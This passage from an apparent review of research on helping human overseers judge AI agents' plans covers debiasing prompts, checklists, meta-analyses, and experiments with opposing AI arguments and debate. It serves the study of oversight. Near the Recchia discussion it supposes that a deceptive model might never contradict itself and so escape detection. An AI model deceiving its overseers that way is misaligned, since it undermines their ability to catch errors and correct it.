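A second explanation removed most or all of the effect of the first, except when the second explanation concerned the Florida Marlins, a new team that people expected to finish last. Hirt and Markman argue that a plausible second outcome makes people realise the result is less certain than they thought, so they consider other outcomes too, and that an implausible one doesn't have this effect.

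The fans' rankings support this account. People who had explained a victory by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team any higher, but they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, which the instructions had not mentioned, at about second place instead of third. The Phillies were leading at the time and went on to finish first. The prompt therefore moved people towards the actual winner, though one season is too little to assess anyone's calibration.

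Still, the fans who explained nothing gave the Expos about the same chance as the fans who explained two plausible winners, so the second explanation corrected an error that the first had caused. Another of Hirt and Markman's experiments suggests that a second explanation may not correct errors people already had.

In that experiment, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test. The evidence therefore showed no link between taking risks and success. On a scale where 7 meant no link and higher numbers meant that risk-taking helped, students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained why risk-taking might help averaged 10.1, and those who explained why it might hurt averaged 5.9. Students who explained two of the possible relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whether or not the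 two were opposites.

The second explanation thus returned students to where they would have been without either explanation, which was still above the 7 that the test answers supported. The students may have had other reasons for thinking that good firefighters take risks. But an overseer who thought migrations were easy before reading the agent's plan could likewise answer the prompt, stop being swayed by the agent and remain too optimistic.

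Hirt and Markman's remaining experiment complicates the idea that these prompts work by changing what people retrieve. They gave 548 students facts about two school football teams and had some of them explain two victories by the same team, one narrow and one convincing. Explaining both victories removed the bias towards that team about as well as explaining a victory by each team. Yet the facts these students listed from memory still favoured that team. So balanced recall can't be necessary, at least in this task. Perhaps the second explanation changed how people used the facts, by leading them to imagine several ways the game could go.

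### When ten alternatives are worse than two

In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that asking people for ten alternatives worked less well than asking for two. They gave students a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of the students were also told who had won, about half of them that it was the British and the rest that it was the Gurkhas. Some then listed either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, 79 students judged how likely the reported winner would have seemed if they had not known the result.

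| What students knew and did | Judged probability of the reported winner |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the result, listed two thoughts | 54% |
| Knew the result, asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

For the students who did not know the result, the figure is the average probability they gave to whichever side they judged. Knowing the result raised the estimate by 10 points, which is the hindsight bias. Asking for ten thoughts doubled the bias to 20 points, although such a prompt is meant to reduce it. When students listed two thoughts, the bias was no longer statistically significant, but their estimate was also not significantly lower than that of students who listed nothing. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that listing ten thoughts increases the bias and only weak evidence that listing two reduces it. Each group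 had only about 20 students.

The first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Students who did not know the result of the contest gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning on average. Among students who were told the result, those who had listed two thoughts gave the reported loser a 45% chance, and those who had been asked for ten gave it 24%. The first group is not fully comparable with the other two, because it judged whether a side "will" win and they judged whether it "could have" won. But the two groups that listed thoughts answered the same question, and their averages differed by about 21 points.

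Sanna and colleagues explain the backfire by how hard the task felt. People can draw conclusions from how easily thoughts come to mind, as well as from their content. Someone who struggles to think of a seventh way the Gurkhas could have won may conclude that there weren't many ways, and therefore that a British victory was likely all along. Students rated listing ten thoughts as much harder than listing two, and those asked for ten listed fewer than nine on average. Students who found the task harder also gave the reported winner a higher probability (a correlation of 0.78).

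The idea came from a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. People who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive then rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. The pattern reversed when people could blame background music for the difficulty of recalling examples.

A simpler possible explanation is that people use their best ideas first, so the last few of ten are probably weak, and averaging the strength of all ten might make the alternative less convincing. Two follow-ups make this less likely to be the full explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 thoughts increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was in the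 opposite direction.

Contracting the brow muscles makes thinking feel harder. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who did this while considering alternatives judged the known outcome more likely, but people who listed many thoughts about how that outcome came about judged it less likely.

Sanna led the original experiments and both follow-ups, which is a reason for caution. Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reported that Sanna resigned that year after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, raised concerns about odd statistical patterns in some of Sanna's papers. Headlines collected in Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* record an eighth retraction in January 2013 and another that September. According to Orthopedics This Week, Simonsohn had no evidence that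 Sanna's co-authors had manipulated data. None of these reports shows a problem with the hindsight experiments, but they make evidence from other researchers more valuable.

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In experiments on this tendency, people who listed many reasons for an alternative outcome clung to their original belief more than people who listed few. These results are some evidence for the general effect, but they do not directly replicate the experiments with two and ten thoughts.

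Suppose an approval form asks for ten ways the migration could fail. The overseer thinks of a full disk, a lost connection and rejected records, then gets stuck. If Sanna and colleagues are right, the overseer may take this difficulty as a sign that the plan is safer than it first seemed. That conclusion can be reasonable, since an expert who can't think of a single way for a plan to fail has some reason to think it is safe. But almost anyone would find it hard to name ten for any plan, so the difficulty comes more from the number the form asks for than from the safety of the migration.

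The finding does not necessarily conflict with Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, which asked for every possible reason. Participants had no quota and gave about three reasons per question, so they could stop before the task became difficult.

### Prior commitment and correct first judgments

People may also fail to do what the prompt asks. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, 11 of the 66 people asked to write reasons against their own answers wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of them. These people had no stake in the answers to questions such as whether the Sabines were Roman. An overseer who has already told a manager that a migration will go ahead has much more reason to avoid finding a serious objection.

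Lawyers predicting how their own cases will end have a similar stake. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) asked some of them to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals, and found no improvement in calibration. This result is important because the lawyers were making real predictions in their own field, but it doesn't prove that commitment was the reason the exercise failed. Lawyers may already have considered the obvious objections, in which case writing them down would add little. A premortem, which asks people to assume they have failed, might have more effect on them.

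People who know more about a subject seem to be less swayed by a persuasive explanation. In Hirt and Markman's baseball experiment, fans who knew more about the sport were less affected by explaining an Expos victory. Experienced engineers may therefore need the prompt less than people who rely on the agent's account.

A prompt that makes people doubt themselves can also do harm when they were right. Koriat and colleagues found no sign of this overall. People who wrote an objection after choosing an answer were correct 65.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% on the ordinary questions. But their participants were overconfident, and the same prompt could make probability estimates less accurate among overseers who are already too cautious.

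*Known Unknowns* (2015) offers a possible way round this problem. It argues that people are often overconfident because they neglect what they don't know, not only because they favour the evidence on one side. Asking people to list the unknowns reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative, and it lowered confidence mainly on topics where confidence had been too high. For the migration, the form could ask the overseer what they would need to find out to be sure. An overseer who doesn't know which systems read the database would have reason to be less confident, while one who had checked could reasonably stay at 90%.

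### Whether to ask for alternatives or supply them

A designer can have overseers think of alternatives themselves or list alternatives on the form. Koehler's 1994 experiments support the first approach. People who generated their own hypotheses before making a prediction were less overconfident than people who evaluated hypotheses someone else had written. Hirt and Markman suggest that this is because the first group considered more alternatives. An overseer whose form lists three possible failures may assess only those three.

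Hirt and Markman's results show no such advantage. Fans who chose the second team themselves gave the Expos 45%, the same as fans who had to explain a Cardinals victory. But both groups wrote their own explanations, and the experimenters supplied at most the name of the team. That suggests a compromise in which the form names one plausible failure, such as another system being unable to read the new database, and the overseer explains how it could happen. The designer provides something the overseer might have missed, and the overseer still has to connect it to the plan.

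The named failure has to be plausible for the plan, or the overseer may discount it, as the baseball fans did with the Marlins. So the designer would have to choose a failure for each plan, or have an AI system do so.

Overseers' training may also affect whether they use the alternatives they see. McKenzie (1998), in *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, taught people to recognise two invented illnesses from patients' symptoms. Some learned to tell the two illnesses apart, while others learned to tell each one from good health. This second group tended to neglect the other illness when diagnosing patients, although a symptom common to both, such as a cough, doesn't help to decide between them. A simple change in how McKenzie asked for their confidence made them consider the other illness more.

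An overseer who has studied only successful plans could make the same mistake. A detailed timetable may look reassuring until the overseer learns that failed migrations had detailed timetables too. Training that shows successful and failed plans side by side would make such shared features easier to notice, and might reduce the need for the approval question to correct the mistake.

The evidence favours asking for one or two alternatives, or for as many as come to mind, over setting a high quota. There is much less evidence on how many alternatives a designer can safely supply. If high quotas backfire because thinking of many alternatives feels difficult, a supplied list of ten failures should not backfire unless it is hard to read, since reading it requires no search of memory. If they backfire because the ideas are weak, ten poor suggestions could do harm whoever wrote them. An experimenter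 could separate the two explanations by asking some overseers to write ten ways a plan might fail and giving others those same ten to read.

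## Meta-analyses of debiasing training and reasoning aids

Many of the experiments described so far had only 20 to 40 people in each group, which is too few to measure a small effect reliably. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, which can give a more precise estimate than any one of them. The meta-analyses most relevant to overseers cover students taught about bias, doctors who use checklists and other reasoning aids, and people reminded that they could spend their money on something else. The average effects are small, and some of the medical evidence suggests that a checklist can make judgments of easy cases worse.

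### Reading an effect size

Experimenters score judgment on different scales, so reviewers convert each result to a standardised effect size before they average them. The usual measures are Cohen's d and Hedges' g, which adds a correction for small samples:

g = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose untrained overseers average 60 points on a test of judgment, with a standard deviation of 10. If trained overseers average 62.6, g is 0.26.

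The effect size g may be easier to picture as the chance that a randomly picked trained person scores better than a randomly picked untrained one. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, that chance is Φ(g/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance is 50% with no effect and Φ(0.18), or 57%, with a g of 0.26.

### Lessons about bias

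In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found that teaching students to avoid biases had an average effect of g = 0.26. They identified 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, and calculated the average from 160 results in 41 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.39, which corresponds to a 54% to 61% chance that a trained student does better than an untrained one. This interval is for the average, so the effect of a particular course could easily fall outside it.

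Some biases seem easier to reduce than others. Swaryandini told the news site EducationHQ that overconfidence was relatively easy to shift. This fits the experiments in which people became less overconfident after writing down reasons against their answers. The representativeness heuristic seemed harder to reduce. People use it when they judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. For example, an overseer might trust a migration plan because it looks like the work of a careful engineer.

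Most of the trials taught strategies for thinking, and Swaryandini said in a University of Queensland (2025) press release that training on a range of biases was the most helpful. Swaryandini also argued that proper feedback on their judgments would make people more accurate, because without it they tend to remember only the times they were right. A developer could give overseers such feedback by telling them the next morning which of the plans they approved had failed. But Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to identify which teaching methods work best, so this suggestion still needs testing.

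All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their design or reporting could have distorted the results. The tests used to measure outcomes also often resembled the lessons, so a student who avoided confirmation bias just after learning about it may only have learned to recognise that kind of exercise. Swaryandini and colleagues therefore accept that teaching can reduce bias on the tasks it targets, but leave open whether it improves decisions outside the classroom.

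Some evidence suggests that debiasing training can improve decisions made outside the training. PsyPost describes a field test in which graduate business students played a computer game designed to reduce bias, which US intelligence analysts have also used. The students solved a business case either before or after the game, and the researchers disguised the connection between the two. Students who had already played, an average of 18 days earlier, were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis than those who had not yet played.

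*Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) found much larger effects among 397 undergraduates. It reported that critical thinking classes, compared with other philosophy classes, had effects above 0.80 on several biases, including neglect of opportunity costs (the benefits people give up by not choosing something else). With an effect of 0.80, a student from the critical thinking class would have a 71% chance of doing better than one from another class. The effects lasted at least 16 months. But if students chose their own classes, those who wanted to reason better may have chosen critical thinking. A class also involves far more practice than a sentence on an approval form, so the result is more relevant to a developer who employs the same annotators for months and could afford to train them.

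### Reasoning aids for doctors

Most training studies measure success by a reduction in bias, which doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Someone who learns to distrust first impressions will show less confirmation bias but may also abandon impressions that were right. Medical studies can measure accuracy directly by using cases with a known diagnosis, and their participants have professional knowledge, as many overseers do.

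Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 29 controlled experiments involving 2,732 medical students and professionals. They included only tools meant for use at work, such as aids a doctor could consult while diagnosing a patient. The results varied a good deal, and an estimated 70% of the variation between studies went beyond what chance would produce (I² = 70%).

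Three of the studies trained people to use the tool before measuring its effect. Excluding these studies lowered I² to 38% and gave an average effect of 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.29. At that average, a doctor who uses such a tool would have about a 56% chance of being more accurate than one who doesn't. Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important, which is reasonable when a missed diagnosis can kill someone. They found no factor associated with larger improvements, so their average doesn't show which kind of tool a designer should choose.

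Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals but could pool only those on reflection, because methodological problems made the others unsuitable. In guided reflection, a doctor typically suggests alternative diagnoses and looks for evidence for and against each before settling on an answer. This resembles the consider-the-opposite prompt but is more structured. The average effect across the pooled studies was 0.38, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.52.

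That estimate covers studies published up to 2016. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared a short and a long version of guided reflection with first impressions among 186 students and found no effect on accuracy. One trial doesn't cancel a meta-analysis, but this one was fairly large for the field and makes 0.38 look optimistic. Lambe and colleagues also point out that guided reflection takes a lot of time. An overseer who approves dozens of requests a day could hardly use it for every command, but could use it for a database migration.

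The evidence for diagnostic checklists is more mixed. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) found 25 checklists, many of which nobody had tested for their effect on errors. Of the 14 studies that tested this, seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. Four of the five before-and-after studies found an improvement, compared with only two of the six randomised trials, which are the stronger design. In a before-and-after study, people may do better simply because they have practised or had another look at the case.

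Both of the successful randomised trials involved reading images or traces. In one, which used chest X-rays with several abnormalities each, people found 50.1% of the abnormalities with a checklist and 41.9% without one. In the other, people reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and 4% without one.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues also sorted the checklists by content. Checklists of tasks for doctors to carry out, such as calculating the heart rate, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Checklists that dealt with thinking, for example by listing possible diagnoses or prompting doctors to pause and consider their biases, did so in four of ten, including the one with mixed results. Some checklists belonged to both groups, and with so few studies the difference could be due to chance. Four of the five successes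 for task checklists also came from studies by Sibbald and colleagues, so a success from a different team would be more convincing than another from theirs.

### Lists with content and prompts to think again

*Evidence on Use of Clinical Reasoning Checklists for Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2020), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), makes a different distinction, between content-specific and process-focused checklists. Content-specific checklists supply knowledge about the case, such as steps for reading an ECG or diagnoses that could explain the symptoms. Process-focused checklists contain general questions that would suit any patient, such as "what else can it be?" A form for a database migration could likewise ask the overseer to check that the billing system can read the new database, or just ask what they might have missed.

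AHRQ lists the following experiments.

| Aid | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for reading an ECG | Cardiology fellows | 0.39 errors on average with the checklist, 1.04 without |
| Steps for examining the heart | Hospital doctors in training | Accuracy of 51% with the checklist, 46% before it |
| List of possible diagnoses | Primary care doctors at work | No significant difference |
| General questions that prompt doctors to slow down | Medical students to senior doctors | No significant difference |
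| List of possible diagnoses, or general debiasing questions | Medical students | The list helped with difficult cases; the questions had no significant benefit |
| Steps for reading an ECG, or general debiasing questions | Doctors in training and cardiology fellows | No overall difference between either checklist and none |

The general questions in the fourth row come from *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), a randomised trial that used cases designed to provoke biases. The questions spell SLOW, and one of them is "what if the opposite is true?" The trial therefore included a form of the consider-the-opposite prompt, but it found no effect. Perhaps self-doubt can't give doctors knowledge they lack. Doctors who read four questions may also give little thought to any of them.

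AHRQ concludes that aids with content look more promising, but the evidence is thin. Only the last two experiments in the table compared the two types directly, and the list did better in just one. Al-Khafaji and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either, because their review grouped lists of diagnoses and reminders about bias together as aids to thinking. In both reviews, specific steps have the best record. For the migration, such a step might be "open the backup log and confirm that the backup finished".

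The checklist for examining the heart helped only when the doctors could get more information while using it. The same condition is important for approval forms. If overseers must say whether another system reads the database but can't look it up, they can only guess or trust the agent. A checklist on a screen that shows only the agent's plan might therefore achieve very little, however good its items are.

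How much a list helps also depends on how difficult the case is. In the experiment with medical students (Shimizu and colleagues, 2013), accuracy was 67% with the list of diagnoses and 60% without it, according to Al-Khafaji and colleagues. But AHRQ reports that checklists lowered accuracy on the easy cases, so the gain apparently came from the difficult ones. A student whose first impression of an easy case is right may change a correct answer after seeing more suggestions.

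The remedy of showing the list only for difficult cases is hard to apply because, as AHRQ notes, doctors often can't tell in advance which cases those are. Overseers have the same problem, since a migration can look routine because the plan omits the billing system. Some studies also found that novices benefited more than experts, probably because they had more to learn from a list. But the cardiology fellows in the table were not novices, so a list can still help people with expertise.

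AHRQ gives several reasons why experiments may overstate the benefit of checklists. Researchers often choose difficult cases, recruit students and junior doctors, and require them to use the checklist every time, whereas doctors at work use checklists inconsistently. Checklists can also take time and lead doctors to order more tests, and few studies have measured these effects.

### A one-line reminder of alternatives

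The evidence closest in form to a reworded feedback question comes from research on shopping. Frederick and colleagues (2009) asked people whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99 or not buy it. For some of them, the second option added that they would keep the money for other purchases. This addition lowered the share willing to buy from 75% to 55%, although everybody presumably knew that unspent money can buy other things. The result suggests opportunity cost neglect, in which people consider an option without thinking of what they must give up for it.

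*Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments of this kind, with 14,005 observations. The average effect was 0.22, much smaller than the 0.45 to 0.85 in the original experiments. Without those original experiments, the average fell to 0.16 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22).

For choices, an odds ratio is easier to interpret than a standard deviation. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The reminder multiplied the odds of choosing the option it favoured by 1.48 across all the experiments, and by 1.34 when the original ones are excluded. If half the people would have declined to buy without the reminder, an odds ratio of 1.34 raises that share to 1.34/2.34, or 57%. An odds ratio of 1.48 raises it to about 60%, which is 120 people for every 100 who would otherwise decline. Maguire and colleagues describe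 the 1.48 as 148 people for every 100, which confuses odds with numbers of people.

A reminder would change even fewer decisions if users already approve nearly everything. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent imply that users refuse 3% of its commands. If the form reminded them that they could ask for a safer command, an odds ratio of 1.34 would raise refusals only to about 4%. The shopping experiments don't show whether the additional refusals would be of dangerous commands.

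The experiments can't settle that kind of question because there was usually no correct choice. Researchers infer neglect from the change in people's choices, assuming that a reminder would not affect anyone who had already considered the alternatives. But a reminder might also suggest to people that buying is unwise, or make them exaggerate what they are giving up. Maguire and colleagues cite research by Weiss and Kivetz that found people can overestimate opportunity costs when outside constraints limit their choices. The original reminder also described only one option in more detail, and the unpacking experiments showed that this alone can shift judgments.

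It is uncertain whether the effect extends to professional decisions. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) tested members of the Swedish public and international experts in health care priority-setting. People reminded of other uses for the money were 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to invest in a health programme. But of the three policy studies that Maguire and colleagues pooled, one found no effect, one a moderate effect and one a fairly large one. More than half of the 39 experiments concerned consumer purchases, and nearly all the choices were hypothetical.

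### What an average can hide

Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave others unpublished, may partly explain why early results were larger than later ones. A trial with 20 people in each group needs an observed difference of about 0.64 standard deviations to reach conventional statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.20, trials this small that reach significance will exaggerate it at least threefold, and a meta-analysis that includes only those trials will exaggerate it too.

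Maguire and colleagues found that larger experiments had effects closer to zero, which is a sign of publication bias. The pattern was no longer statistically significant without the original experiments, and they describe 0.16 as the effect after controlling for publication bias. But leaving out one unusually positive article doesn't restore negative results that nobody published, so the true average could be lower than that. Swaryandini and colleagues also report some risk of publication bias in the studies of teaching.

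Averaging causes a separate problem when an aid helps in some cases and harms in others. Suppose a list of failures raises overseers' accuracy from 50% to 60% on difficult plans, but lowers it from 90% to 80% on easy ones because they start to doubt sound plans. These numbers are invented, but Shimizu and colleagues found this pattern. The average then depends on which plans the experimenter includes.

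| Share of plans that are difficult | Accuracy without the list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 64% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 82% | 76% |

With equal numbers of easy and difficult plans, the experiment shows no average effect, because the list raised accuracy by 10 points on difficult plans and lowered it by 10 points on easy ones. With mostly difficult plans, the list looks useful, but a company whose plans are mostly easy would lose accuracy if it adopted the list based on that result. Opposite effects also cancel across experiments. A reviewer who gives equal weight to a trial of serious, overlooked failures with a g of 0.40 and a trial of remote ones with a g of −0.40 will report an average of zero.

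*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) describes a real average that misled in a related way. A 2023 meta-analysis of attempts to correct false beliefs about science reported an average effect of 0.11, not significantly different from zero, and concluded that the attempts had failed. But it had combined two outcomes: how far people's beliefs improved after a correction (an average of 0.48) and how far the false belief persisted (an average of −0.39). The corrections had reduced false beliefs without eliminating them. Simmons compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five more they had hoped to lose, and declaring that the diet had no effect.

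Simmons thinks most meta-analytic averages are meaningless because the studies they combine differ so much. That seems too severe for the experiments on opportunity-cost reminders, most of which used close variants of one design. The criticism applies better to the teaching trials, which covered many biases and methods. Their average effect of 0.26 is evidence that teaching can reduce bias, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular lesson.

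### Applying the results to a feedback form

The medical studies come closest to testing what an approval form should achieve, because people used an aid while judging a case and researchers could check their answers. Staal and colleagues' average suggests that a form that helps overseers reason would make them slightly more accurate. But the doctors in such studies generally reach their own diagnosis, whereas an overseer judges an answer an AI has already given. The list could help overseers more than the aids helped doctors, because the agent's plan mentions few alternatives, or less, because of automation bias. The averages can't show which is true, or whether overseers would still read the list at their hundredth approval.

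They do indicate how large a test would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, an experimenter needs about 390 overseers in each group. With 40 in each, the chance is only about one in seven, so a developer who tries a new question on a small team and sees no improvement has learned little. The developer could use fewer overseers by having each judge many plans, some with the list and some without. But overseers who have seen the list may remember it when it is gone. To avoid this, the developer could have them judge one set of plans without the list and then another set with it, while a second group judges both sets without it to measure the effect of practice.

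## Experiments that show overseers of AI arguments for more than one answer

An overseer who knows little about databases may struggle to say why a migration might fail, but an AI system could suggest reasons. The approval form would show one argument that the plan will succeed and another that it will fail, and the overseer would judge between them. Researchers have tested this approach on people judging AI answers, using questions with known answers so that they could measure whether judgments improved. Opposing arguments seem to help people who would otherwise often be wrong, but they may worsen the judgments of overseers who could usually rely on the AI.

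### Two arguments before a conversation

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four questions with two possible answers each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Most people know little about these subjects, and participants' first guesses were right only 55% of the time. They could then question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023, for as long as they liked. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

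Before this conversation, Recchia and colleagues had half of the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This step built on Lord and colleagues' consider-the-opposite experiments. The paper's introduction to the experiment names GPT-4 as the model that wrote the arguments, but its appendix on the materials names ChatGPT 3.5. The appendix is probably right, because the tutorial told participants that the arguments came from the same assistant they would question.

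| Measure | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. A log-odds shift of 1.60 takes someone from 50% to 83%, while a shift of 1.07 takes them only to 74%. The arguments therefore made people noticeably less inclined to adopt the model's answer.

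Trusting the model less is useful only if people do so when it is wrong. Everyone moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but the arguments did not significantly widen that gap (p = 0.48). In the planned tests, the arguments also did not significantly improve accuracy or the probability people gave to the right answer. The model alone scored 75%. People who only had the conversation did significantly worse, and people who read both arguments did not, but this doesn't establish that the arguments helped.

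An unplanned comparison was more encouraging. On questions where the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not (p < .001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on questions where it was right. Because the comparison was unplanned, another experiment should repeat it before developers rely on the result.

How people caught the model's errors also limits how far the result applies to newer systems. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 got it right anyway. In 20 of those cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or both. The other 12 involved mistakes in entering the answer, outside help, prior knowledge or conversations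 that produced nothing useful. A more capable model would presumably contradict itself less often, and a deceptive one might never do so.

People who had not read the arguments had better Brier scores (p = .006). People who read both arguments scored 0.376. These scores probably add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the scale used so far. On the single-answer scale, 0.376 would be remarkably bad, since someone who was always certain and right 73% of the time would score only 0.27. On the doubled scale, always answering 50% scores 0.5, and an overseer who read nothing and gave the model's answer a 75% chance every time would score 0.375, almost exactly what people who read both arguments scored.

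Recchia and colleagues explain the worse score by noting that the two groups were about equally accurate, but people without the arguments were more confident in the model's answers, which were usually right. They add that the difference might not appear in other settings. Average confidence alone can't explain the score, because giving 74% confidence on every question would score slightly better than giving 83% when the model is right 75% of the time. The explanation works if confidence varied widely and the arguments left many people's confidence far below 75% on questions the model got right.

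### When a second argument is worth showing

Any prompt that makes overseers doubt an AI involves a trade-off. Let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Suppose the prompt raises overseers' accuracy by g when the AI is wrong and lowers it by c when the AI is right. Overall accuracy then changes by

(1 − q)g − qc

so the prompt helps only if (1 − q)g > qc. When the AI is right 75% of the time, g must be more than three times c. When it is right 95% of the time, g must be more than 19 times c. A prompt that improved accuracy with last year's model could therefore reduce it with this year's, even if overseers respond to it in the same way.

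For example, suppose that 95 of every 100 migration plans are sound, and that seeing an opposing argument leads overseers to catch another 20% of the bad plans but also to reject another 2% of the sound ones. They would catch one more bad plan (0.2 × 5) but wrongly reject 1.9 more sound ones (0.02 × 95), so they would make more mistakes overall.

But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. A missed error could destroy customer records, while a false alarm might only delay the migration by a night. If a missed error costs k times as much as a false alarm, the prompt is worthwhile when

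k(1 − q)g > qc

The table shows how many points of accuracy the prompt must add when the AI is wrong for each point it subtracts when the AI is right.

| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Both mistakes cost the same | Missed error costs 10 times as much | Missed error costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 | 2 |

In the example, g is ten times c, so the opposing argument does more good than harm once a missed error is more than 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. But a high value of k can justify almost any source of doubt, including some no better than rejecting every plan. If k is 50 and 95% of plans are sound, approving every plan does as much harm as 2.5 false alarms per plan on average (0.05 × 50), while rejecting every plan produces only 0.95 false alarms per plan. A company in that position needs a stronger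 safeguard, such as a rehearsal on a copy of the database, more than a better question.

We can apply the formula to Recchia and colleagues' results. People who read both arguments were 4 points more accurate overall, and the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions. If the arguments didn't change accuracy when the model was right, they must have added about 16 points when it was wrong. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same 16 points would raise overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, and a loss of one point on the other questions would cancel the gain. Such a loss is plausible given a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. In that study, weak AI judges who read opposing arguments did better when the AI they were overseeing was wrong, but worse when it was right.

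### Debates with human judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more elaborate version called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and respond to each other, and a judge decides which one is right. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often have firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether a claim was true, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or a single copy that argued for one. The single copy argued for the right answer about half the time.

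Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 sessions with one adviser, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also led to a better Brier score (0.231, compared with 0.335 with one adviser), but this was only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. In the 140 one-adviser sessions where people began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept their answer.

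But an adviser that is wrong half of the time is a weak baseline. Developers would not ask people to rely on such a system, and overseers normally see the answer an AI would really give. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how debate would compare with a better adviser. People were 84% accurate when the adviser was right and 37% accurate when it was wrong. With debate they were 70% accurate, which is 14 points worse than with a right adviser and 33 points better than with a wrong one. By the break-even formula, debate produces more accurate judgments only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

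With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the same figures imply an accuracy of about 82%, well above debate's 70%. Debate would then be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least eight times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes that people would respond to a reliable adviser as they did to an unreliable one. They would probably learn to trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

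In a larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on less familiar subjects. They analysed the answers of 507 people across five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and concluded they were not viable.

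In the main experiment, 92 people chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant increase after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

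The 16-point improvement is an uncertain estimate. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. These people also started lower than those in the other experiments, who began between 50% and 52%, so part of the gain may be a recovery from a poor start. Two of those other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points after reading, but neither increase was significant after adjustment. Across all three groups, roughly 320 people, the gain was about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than 16.

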